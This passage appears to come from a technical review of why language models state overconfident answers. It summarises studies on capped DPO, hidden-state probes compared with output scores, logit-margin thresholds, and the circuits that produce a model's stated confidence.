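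The first step is correct, but the push weakens quickly, falling at $\beta\Delta=4$ to less than 4% of its strength at $\Delta=0$. It also continues only if every pair has a single fixed label. If raters preferred $y_w$ 70% of the time and the data contained both verdicts in that proportion, the expected loss would be lowest at $\beta\Delta=\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$, and training would stop increasing $\Delta$ there. Preference datasets usually record one verdict per pair, so repeated passes over the same pairs keep pushing in one direction.

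The link from $\Delta$ to overconfidence about facts is less certain. $\Delta$ sums over all the tokens of two responses, and the model can increase it by making the rejected response less likely, without becoming more confident in any first token. The proof also assumes that the reference model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary when it has not learned a fact. For Mistral-7B that would mean an entropy near 10.4, but the base model's measured first-token entropy averages about 3.1. The researchers also saw no runaway margin growth in Qwen3-8B under DPO.

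Their remedy is to cap the margin:

$$L=-\ln\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\,M_{\max})\bigr),\qquad M_{\max}=M_0\exp\!\left(-\gamma\frac{H_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\ln|V|}\right)$$

Once $\beta\Delta$ exceeds $M_{\max}$, the loss for that pair is constant, so the pair no longer affects training. $H_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's entropy at the first token, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $M_0=3.8$ and $\gamma=1$ are settings. The cap $M_{\max}$ is slightly lower when the reference model is less certain. For the post-trained Mistral-7B, with an entropy of about 0.9, it is 3.5 instead of 3.8. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO produced 153 near-certain errors, a fixed cap 142 and the entropy-dependent cap 138, so the fixed cap accounted for most of the reduction.

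The main experiment trained the post-trained Mistral-7B further on 3,000 preference pairs for ten passes through the data. Before this training, the model gave 1,615 wrong answers with near certainty on the full set of questions.

| Epoch | Errors, ordinary DPO | Errors, capped DPO | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, capped DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 45.8% | 47.5% |
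| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The main reported reduction of 35.3% comes from epoch 8, when ordinary DPO has degraded the model most. After one epoch the reduction is 2.4%. The cap mostly prevents extended DPO from making the model worse. It leaves the errors of earlier post-training largely in place, since the base Mistral-7B makes fewer than 100. ECE still rose under the cap, from 0.279 after one epoch to 0.363 after ten, compared with 0.410 for ordinary DPO. The experiment supports the view that unlimited margins contribute to overconfidence, at least when a developer trains for many epochs on a small dataset.

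### Holding the right answer and registering doubt

A model can lack the right answer and still hold a signal that its own answer is doubtful. Researchers therefore need to test for the correct token separately from testing for any difference between right and wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues measured where the correct token ranked when a model was confidently wrong. On TriviaQA its median rank was 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen3-8B. On PopQA, whose subjects are more obscure, it was 42 and 16. The correct token ranked first in only about 4% of confident errors, in both the base and post-trained models. For example, when asked which country the Battle of Waterloo was fought in, Qwen3-8B answered "France" with a confidence of 0.989. The logit lens ranked "Belgium" second at layer 16 and eighteenth just before the end of the network. For the founding year of the University of San Diego,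 the correct answer ranked twelfth at layer 16 and then fell to 95th. A method that promotes the second-ranked token would therefore recover few of the correct answers.

For the second test, they trained linear probes on 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong answers, all near-certain. The table gives AUROC by layer.

| Version of Mistral-7B | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
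| Labelled "base" | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.809 |
| After ten epochs of ordinary DPO | 0.735 | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| After ten epochs of capped DPO | 0.728 | 0.779 | 0.807 | 0.823 |

Ordinary DPO raised the number of near-certain errors by about a third over the ten epochs but left the probe results essentially unchanged. This is good evidence that the extra overconfidence didn't come from erasing the signal. It is weaker evidence about post-training as a whole, because it is unclear what the "base" row measures. The base Mistral-7B made only 97 near-certain errors in the main comparison, so it can't have supplied 2,000 of its own. The row may describe the post-trained checkpoint from which DPO started, as it does elsewhere in the paper, or the probes may have used answers from a shared pool.

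Huang and colleagues cite these probes in the main text as evidence that the hidden states don't secretly retain the correct answer, and in the appendix as proof that truthfulness remains linearly separable. The probes predict only whether the answer is right, so they are evidence about the second conclusion but not about whether the hidden states contain the correct token. The results also contradict the paper's statement that a confident error produces no early warning inside the network, because at layer 8, where the logit margin is near zero, the probe's AUROC is already above 0.73.

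Part of that signal may come from the questions. PopQA questions make up 72% of the post-trained Mistral-7B's near-certain errors, but 50% of its near-certain right answers. A classifier that used only each question's dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.61 on that mix. The probes do clearly better, but the paper has no text-only baseline, so it is unclear how much they improve on what question wording alone could predict.

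Some uncertainty signal also remains at the output. Huang and colleagues tested several error detectors on 500 right and 500 wrong answers, all with confidence of 0.95 or above. Agreement among ten samples was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for the post-trained Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. One reason is that 68% of Mistral's near-certain errors gave the same wrong answer on resampling. Token probability reached 0.661 and 0.723, and the entropy of the final distribution 0.686 and 0.732. So the near-chance AUROC of semantic entropy reported earlier doesn't show that the model has lost all uncertainty signal.

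The remaining output signal is modest. Among Mistral-7B's 5,537 near-certain answers, discarding the 20% with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7%. The probes' AUROC of about 0.80 suggests that filtering by hidden states would raise accuracy more, though the two tests used different sets of answers.

### The middle layers

The signal that separates right from wrong answers may be strongest well before the last layer. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, fitted a logistic regression at every layer to predict, before the model answers, whether its answer will be right. They used 16 question sets covering facts, science, mathematics and code. In the base version of Mistral-7B, these predictions were most accurate on average at layer 17 of 32. Across models, the best layers were between one half and three quarters of the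 way through the network. In the Llama models, precision (the share of answers flagged as wrong that were wrong) dropped markedly in the last layers.

The probes trained by Huang and colleagues don't show this peak, since their AUROC is highest at layer 31. However, they cover only near-certain answers and four layers, and the two papers use different measures. In both papers, a probe can detect likely errors by the middle of the network, several layers before the logit lens shows a clear preference for any token. An early layer can contain a sign that recall is failing without favouring a particular answer.

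Cohen and colleagues also report that instruction tuning strengthens the signal and moves its peak several layers earlier. Their results at the best layer for each question set support the claim of a stronger signal for only one of two model pairs. Average probe accuracy over the 16 sets rises from 68.7% to 72.5% after post-training for Llama-3.1-8B, but is nearly unchanged for Qwen3-14B, at 72.3% before and 72.0% after. The signal doesn't disappear in either pair. But probe accuracies are hard to compare before and after post-training, as the previous section showed, and the researchers don't compare the probes with the models' own output confidence.

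The direction that predicts errors also varies by subject. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on different question sets had almost perpendicular weights. A probe trained on one set often did little better than chance on another, though probes transferred somewhat among the mathematics sets and among the factual sets. A layer can therefore hold plenty of information about errors but no single general measure of doubt that the output layer could use.

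### Averaging over layers

If the last layer exaggerates confidence, a simple fix is to rely on it less. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, do this with a method called EAGLE. They show the model its own answer and ask for a rating from 0 to 9. They then apply the output layer to the hidden states of the last $k$ layers and average the resulting logits. With $\bar z_s$ as the average logit of the digit $s$, the confidence is the expected rating:

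$$C=\sum_{s=0}^{9}s\,\frac{e^{\bar z_s}}{\sum_{s'=0}^{9}e^{\bar z_{s'}}}$$

For the post-trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, taking the most likely digit from the last layer gave an ECE of 0.279. Using the expected rating from that layer lowered it to 0.188, and averaging over layers lowered it to 0.017. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same changes lowered ECE less, from 0.316 to 0.305 and then to 0.221.

EAGLE improved calibration much more than ranking. Averaged over three datasets, its AUROC for Llama 3 8B was 0.616, compared with 0.605 for P(True). On MMLU its ECE was 0.004, nearly perfect, but its AUROC was 0.551, barely above chance. This resembles Model C after its score became a constant 0.65. Averaging probably acts much like a temperature. For example, if the margin between two digits is 4 at one layer and 0.3 at the layer before, the average is 2.15, and the rating becomes less extreme without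 any new information about the answer. The method fits no probe, but the researchers tuned its settings on labelled questions. The AUROC gain was larger for Qwen2.5 72B, the biggest model, from 0.578 for the best baseline to 0.648.

EAGLE also doesn't support the idea that the middle layers are best. When Xiao and colleagues varied which layers they averaged, on grade-school maths problems, both ECE and AUROC were best with the last few. This is compatible with the middle-layer peaks that Cohen and colleagues found. EAGLE can use a layer only to the extent that the layer already favours one digit over another, and the logit lens suggests that such preferences form late. A probe can use any direction in the hidden state. (A later section covers the circuits that inflate the stated number itself.)

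Another result suggests that EAGLE's score does more than soften the rating. The researchers sampled five answers to each TriviaQA question and kept the one with the highest score. Compared with using the first sampled answer, this raised accuracy from 71.3% to 74.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 67.5% to 69.4% for Qwen2.5 7B. Because the five answers share a question, the gain can't come from recognizing hard questions. But the researchers didn't compare this with choosing answers by the last layer's rating, so the result doesn't show that the extra layers caused the gain.

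## What the hidden states add to the output

A probe can separate right answers from wrong ones by the middle layers of the network, but the model's output may separate them just as well. How much the hidden states seem to add depends heavily on which output score researchers compare the probe with. A weak score can make information that is also in the output appear to be only in the hidden states.

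### The token that carries the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had base and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B write free-form answers on ten datasets. Earlier probes usually used the last token of the prompt or of the response. But in a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right, so Orgad and colleagues had a language model locate the exact answer and probed the hidden state at its last token. The table gives AUROC for the post-trained models. Winobias tests whether a model can tell which person a pronoun refers to in sentences that invite gender stereotypes.

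| Model and questions | Best output score | Probe, last token of response | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Output scores also improved when computed on only the exact answer tokens. For Mistral on mathematics, the score of the least likely token had an AUROC of 0.51 over the whole response and 0.71 over the answer alone. A probe on an exact answer token should therefore be compared with an output score from the same token. With that baseline, the probe's AUROC advantage ranges from 0.04 for Llama on trivia to about 0.3 on Winobias.

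Most of the advantage disappeared when Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another. The probes still did better than chance, but they rarely beat the best output score, which needs no training, even though the test favored the probes by counting a reversed ranking as a success. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

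Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one the probe scored highest. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some types of question, mainly those on which the model had no clear preference for the right answer. Question difficulty can't explain the gain, because the probe chose among answers to the same question. But the experiment compared the probe only with random choice, majority vote and the model's single most likely answer, not with choosing by token probability.

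### Ranking a thousand answers to one question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made that comparison. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score $S$ ranks answers to the question:

$$K=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(a,\tilde a)\text{ with }S(a)>S(\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs }(a,\tilde a)}$$

Here $a$ is a correct answer and $\tilde a$ an incorrect one. $K$ is like an AUROC over the answers to a single question, except that ties count as zero. Knowledge is external if $S$ uses only token probabilities and internal if $S$ uses the hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external one.

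"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the study sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer if it was missing. The external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal score was a linear probe trained on other questions of the same four kinds.

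Asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma strongly favoured "BMW", which makes an engine called B58. The answer's probability ranked the right answer above the wrong one in three of the eight pairs, P(True) in five and the probe in all eight. Across all questions, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama).

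A badly placed threshold can't explain this gap, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores. But the definition covers every possible external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. P(True) beat the other two everywhere and is why Llama's gap is small, so a better prompt might narrow the gap further. Unlike the external scores, the probe also learned from labelled examples.

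Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy only slightly. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing by the probe raised it to 23.7%. Often, none of the samples contained the right answer. With the reference answer added to the candidates, the probe's choice was right 32.0% of the time. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

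### A model that always answers YES

Free-form answers make these comparisons difficult, because the researcher has to grade them, find the important token and choose an output score. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses fixed options instead and trains two probes, one to predict the right option and one to predict the option the model will choose. The second is often more than 90% accurate. So the hidden states contain evidence about both the right option and the model's eventual choice, and the two can differ.

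The experiments in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* required the model to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The researchers wrote out 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas each, for 600 sets of premises. They paired each set with its true conclusion and with a corrupted one that differed by a single edit, usually a reversal of meaning.

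Qwen3-0.6B, a post-trained model with 600 million parameters, answered YES on all 1,200 trials, so it was right exactly half the time. It also answered YES to another 503 false conclusions that the researchers generated with fixed rules. Reversing the order of the options did not change this.

A linear probe on the same model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964. The researchers trained it on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, rotating through all of them, and chose the layer using only the training structures. Because the model always outputs YES, its answer is correct exactly when the conclusion is valid, so a probe that predicts validity also predicts correctness.

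Some of the signal comes from the conclusion alone, since a corrupted conclusion may sound implausible. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 for a matching probe with the premises. But on conclusions that kept the same words and swapped their roles, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the one with premises reached 0.915. The model therefore computes something from the premises that doesn't appear in its answers.

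### How far one threshold goes

The researchers then measured the logit margin on the same trials. If $h$ is the final hidden state after normalization and $u$ is the difference between the output-matrix rows for YES and NO, the margin is

$$m=z_{\text{YES}}-z_{\text{NO}}=u\cdot h$$

A model restricted to these two words answers YES whenever $m>0$. For Qwen3-0.6B, the margin was positive on every trial, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but valid conclusions usually had larger margins than invalid ones (AUROC 0.887). The model's answers are constant, like Model C's score in the hundred-question example, but its logits are more like Model B's scores, which rank well on a distorted scale.

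Temperature scaling cannot make a positive margin negative, so the researchers changed the threshold instead. They answered YES only when $m>\tau$ and fitted $\tau$ on 29 structures at a time. The best value was about 2.93, which means answering NO unless the model gives YES more than about 19 times the probability of NO. On the held-out structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the threshold gave the same accuracy without any labelled answers, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

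The separation between the two groups of margins explains the 81%. The averages for valid and invalid conclusions are 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.72}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx0.89,\qquad \text{best accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.72}{2}\right)\approx0.81$$

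Both values match the measurements, so a better threshold would gain almost nothing, and any further improvement has to come from a better ranking. The separation along the best probe direction is 2.28 standard deviations.

Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold. They moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%, but increased AUROC only from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, presumably because the extra text allows more computation.

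The picture changes with model size:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage (95% interval) | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |

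The 8-billion-parameter model does worse than the 4-billion one in free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contain neither YES nor NO. Forcing the model to choose between the two words fixes this without using its hidden states.

Both scores are close to the maximum at the largest size, so the probe's advantage of 0.008 is easy to over-interpret. The margin puts 2.0% of pairs in the wrong order and the probe 1.1%, so the probe still removes nearly half of the errors. For the smallest model, it cuts them from 11.3% to 3.6%. The gap may shrink partly because the task becomes easy for larger models. The tests covered only synthetic English tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens when a larger model faces problems that are hard for it.

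### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

The same researchers propose a test for cases in which a model's answers contain no information. It uses the AUROC of the margin and of the probe to distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Margin | Probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Use the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | None from reading the network |

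These correspond to the three cases described at the start: the distorted scale, the ranking lost at the output, and the loss everywhere. Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated on the logic problems, and a small remainder is concealed.

A second task tested whether the method would report a hidden verdict where none existed. An ant starts at the origin and follows moves such as "3 units left", and the model judges a claim about its final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path, so a probe given only the claim could not tell true claims from false ones (AUROC 0.500). Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the hidden-state probe, both close to chance.

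With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a larger gap (0.12) than on the logic problems. Measured above chance, the margin achieves about 83% of the probe's discrimination on logic but only about 43% here. Whether most hidden knowledge is already in the logits therefore depends on the task, even within one small model.

A threshold can't fix every case. The researchers tried 120 combinations of model, question wording, answer labels and option order. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy depended almost entirely on how far the margins were from zero. In the other 30, the model had to reply with an arbitrary letter, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows. With these labels, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC as low as 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse. As with the reversal after reinforcement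 learning, only labelled examples would show that the score needs its sign changed.

Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions on a more natural task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the two kinds in the wrong order. Laubrock argues that a misplaced threshold can't explain this, because it can't produce a ranking worse than chance. However, a classifier based on short sequences of words also did well, so the probes could have succeeded without any information specific to the model.

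### The offset in base models

The all-YES behaviour can occur in models that preference tuning has not taught to agree. In the logic experiments, the base version of Qwen3 0.6B also answered YES almost every time. Its margin had an AUROC of 0.91 but averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The base 4B model's margin averaged only 0.2 standard deviations below zero, and the model was right 91.4% of the time.

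So post-training didn't create the offset in the 0.6B model, and it left the 4B model accurate. The 0.6B model's offset is larger after post-training, at 4.6 standard deviations, but post-training may not be the cause, because the two versions used different prompt formats. With the base model's prompt, the AUROC of the post-trained 0.6B model's margin fell to 0.60, while the 4B model's stayed at 0.98.

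Laubrock's comparisons show that post-training can also improve or worsen the ranking at the output. On the authorship task, it reduced the answers' separation of the two kinds of text by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. On a second task, judging whether statements with and without negation are true, the probes scored at or near their maximum in every model. Several base models' answers did not reflect this information, and post-training corrected that.

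He then added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news texts to the fine-tuning data. The model improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but its ranking of chat messages reversed. Its answers there matched those of a probe trained on the base model with news texts. The hidden states probably contained several cues to authorship, and the training data determined which one the model used in its answers.

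### When the answer gives itself away

The logic experiments began as a study of a more common setting, in which the model writes its own conclusion and a probe predicts whether it is right. The researchers had two language models grade the conclusions independently and built a baseline from ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

For the 4B model, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.947 on new structures under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. Under lenient grading, the values were 0.970 and 0.837. Adding the hidden states to the ten features did not improve performance. The models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, so these errors were obvious from the output.

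Grading by keywords made the problem worse, since it marked 15.7% of the conclusions as right while the strict graders accepted only 5.5%. A probe trained on the keyword grades can learn wording instead of correctness, and the researchers found that this false signal persisted in tests on structures the probe hadn't seen.

The result doesn't carry over to every kind of free answer. Short trivia answers rarely look incomplete, and Xi and colleagues' probe clearly beat a classifier using length, hesitation words and output scores. In small models, the margin can be slim even on factual questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved on the best prompt-feature baseline by about three percentage points or less, no more than the noise between test folds. Researchers have to measure this baseline for each task.

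### Forecasts and stated confidence

The hidden states may add more when compared with the confidence a model states. Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning to forecast news events. The forecaster reads several articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a probability. Their probe uses hidden states from the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the forecast will be right.

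On 3,020 forecasts, a probe on the hidden states ranked answers as well as the model's stated probability did, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for each. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093. The model was right 70% of the time when its stated probability was 0.93.

Much of that ranking may come from the articles. The forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and about 30% of the time otherwise, so a probe could score well by detecting which prompts contain the answer.

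Sarfati and colleagues then trained probes for two general-purpose models that they left unchanged, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. For each model, they used 11,835 forecasts for training, 1,930 for choosing the layer and probe type, and 2,960 for testing.

| | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.669 | 0.691 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.768 | 0.783 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.287 | 0.255 |
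| ECE, probe | 0.054 | 0.102 |
| Probe's AUROC advantage without leaks (95% interval) | 0.055 (−0.006 to 0.111) | 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149) |

The last row accounts for a leak in the probe's input, which stops before the final answer but sometimes includes an answer or a probability that the model drafted earlier in its reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the researchers kept only the 423 forecasts with no drafted answer and a usable stated confidence. For GLM-4.5-Air, they removed forecasts whose reasoning contained a probability, leaving 1,747. They conclude that the probe improved both ranking and calibration for GLM-4.5-Air but reliably improved only calibration for GLM-4.7-Flash.

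The two intervals overlap, and the filters and sample sizes differ, so the results don't establish a difference between the models. Part of the probe's calibration advantage also comes from its thousands of labels, whereas the stated confidence was not recalibrated.

Sarfati and colleagues compared probes with recalibrated output scores on competition mathematics. They trained the probes on 3,999 other mathematics problems and tested them on 580 attempts at 145 competition problems, using Qwen3-8B and a version they had trained to state calibrated confidence. For the trained version, the probe ranked attempts better than the best output score (AUROC 0.929 against 0.865), but the recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe did better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.752 and an ECE of 0.083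 against 0.270.

The hidden states' ranking advantage may still be overestimated. In both cases, the best output score for ranking was the token probability over the whole response. Orgad and colleagues found that such scores improve considerably when computed over only the exact answer, and a long solution contains many tokens that carry little information about whether the result is right.

In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the forecaster's prompt. The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the reasoning text changed no more than it would between repeated runs. The probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases. The researchers describe the probe as a lie detector for the reasoning. But the stated probability is also part of the output, so the probe detected a change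 that was missing from the reasoning text but already visible in the forecast.

### The part that needs internal access

A wrong threshold, an inflated scale or a reversed ranking can be corrected from the output, given the logits and some labelled examples. The logic task did not even require the logits, because four worked examples in the prompt fixed most of the model's answers. These corrections cover most of the gap that the smallest Qwen3 model showed on that task.

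Hidden states are needed only for the ranking information that remains after these corrections. The strongest evidence that some remains comes from tasks the model finds difficult. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, on judging whether a program is correct. They looked for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict by copying components from one run into another and checking whether the answer changed. A probe on that part predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's verdict was right better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.11 higher. The advantage was 0.09 when they moved to a different programming language, but it did not hold consistently for gpt-oss or between benchmarks.

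Some of this advantage may come from a misplaced threshold. Suppose a model's margins would separate right programs from wrong ones at +2 instead of 0. A YES with a margin of +0.5 is then probably wrong and a NO with a margin of −0.5 is probably right, but the model is equally confident in both at any temperature. A probe can learn the difference, but so can a single fitted threshold, which Campos and colleagues did not include among their output scores. Until researchers add that baseline on difficult tasks, 0.1 is better read as an upper estimate of the information the output lacks for code.

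## How a model produces the confidence it states

A model computes token probabilities for every answer, but it states a confidence only when asked. It generates that number as text, like the rest of its reply, so training can teach it to state numbers that have little to do with whether the answer is right.

### Training that rewards sounding sure

Two studies from 2024 trace models' overconfidence to preference tuning. Leng, Huang and colleagues, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that the reward models used in RLHF favour responses that express high confidence, whatever their quality. Zhou and colleagues found that human raters dislike answers that hedge. Reward models learn from raters' judgements, so they can pass this dislike on to the assistant.

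Reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't correct this. As Xi and colleagues point out, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-founded answer, and declining to answer is penalized as much as an error.

Models can overstate their confidence even before post-training. Miao and Ungar asked base models to rate their chances of solving competition mathematics problems. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave an average rating of about 65%, with an ECE of about 0.35, probably almost all of it due to overconfidence.

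### Stored after the answer or worked out on request

A model could work out its confidence when asked for a rating, or it could form an estimate while answering and look it up later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly on the post-trained Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The model first answered a trivia question. A new prompt then showed it the question and its answer, listed ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with "Confidence:".

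The two most important tokens are the line break right after the answer and the final colon, where the model chooses its confidence class. A token's hidden state can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so the hidden state at the line break can't reflect the later request for a rating. If the model works out its confidence only when asked, changing that hidden state should have little effect on the rating.

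The researchers changed the model's stated confidence by activation steering. They took 25 questions that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", all answered correctly, and subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. Adding the resulting vector at the line break raised the ratings on other questions, and subtracting it lowered them. Steering at the line break worked best at layers 21 to 25, and steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the colon before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word.

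Replacing the answer's tokens with uninformative averages lowered the confidence rating to the lowest class. Restoring the line break's original hidden state at layer 25 alone recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's recovered none. In another test, replacing the line break's hidden state on a high-confidence question with one from a low-confidence question lowered the rating more than replacing it with one from another high-confidence question.

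To trace how information about confidence reaches the output, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between certain tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed the digit in 21% of cases, mostly at layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed it in about 20%, mostly at layers 22 to 28. Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

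These effects are partial, so the line break is probably one of several places where the model stores this information. In the longer prompt with ten classes, blocking every later token from reading the answer changed 70% of ratings. Letting only the line break read it lowered this to 40%. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, overwriting the line break had no more effect than the control, probably because the chain of thought already contained the same information.

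The prompt also began by introducing a question and an answer that the model had given before, which may itself lead the model to evaluate the answer. The experiments show that the model forms an estimate before it reads the request for a rating, but they are weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary conversation.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked what the stored estimate contains. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. They conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question instead of just reporting how probable its words were. But the extra variance may have nothing to do with correctness. On the trivia questions, stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71) than the average token log-probability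 was (0.75).

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar compared the direction that predicts a model's accuracy with the one that predicts its stated confidence. They prompted base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B either to solve a problem or to rate their chances without solving it. They fitted one probe to predict sampled accuracy and another to predict the stated number. For Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance in new data and the confidence probe up to 85%.

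The angle between the two weight vectors shows how far the probes use the same direction. If $w_a$ is the accuracy probe's weight vector and $w_c$ the confidence probe's, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(w_a,w_c)=\frac{w_a\cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the two probes was below 0.04 at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random vectors with about 3,600 numbers each, as many as each probe has, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the two probes are almost as unrelated as random vectors.

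Two probes can have perpendicular weights and still make related predictions. If one probe uses only the first number in the hidden state and the other only the second, their weights are perpendicular, but their predictions will agree whenever the two numbers rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence. After they removed all ten accuracy directions from the hidden states, predictions of stated confidence explained 96% to 99% as much variance as before. After they removed the ten confidence directions, predictions of accuracy explained 72% to 96% as much. The two signals were weakly related. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36.

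They then built a steering vector for stated confidence. They gave the model each question with eleven prompts, ranging from one that demanded extreme caution to one with no instruction, and subtracted the average hidden state of its low-confidence replies from that of its high-confidence ones. The table gives the average stated confidence when they added the vector at three strengths. The base models answered mathematics questions. For the post-trained models, they used the vector from their base versions.

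| Model | Base: −0.75 | Base: 0 | Base: +0.75 | Post-trained: −0.75 | Post-trained: 0 | Post-trained: +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 45% | 86% | 11% | 88% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 65% | 99% | 38% | 63% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 66% | 93% | 39% | 88% | 99% |

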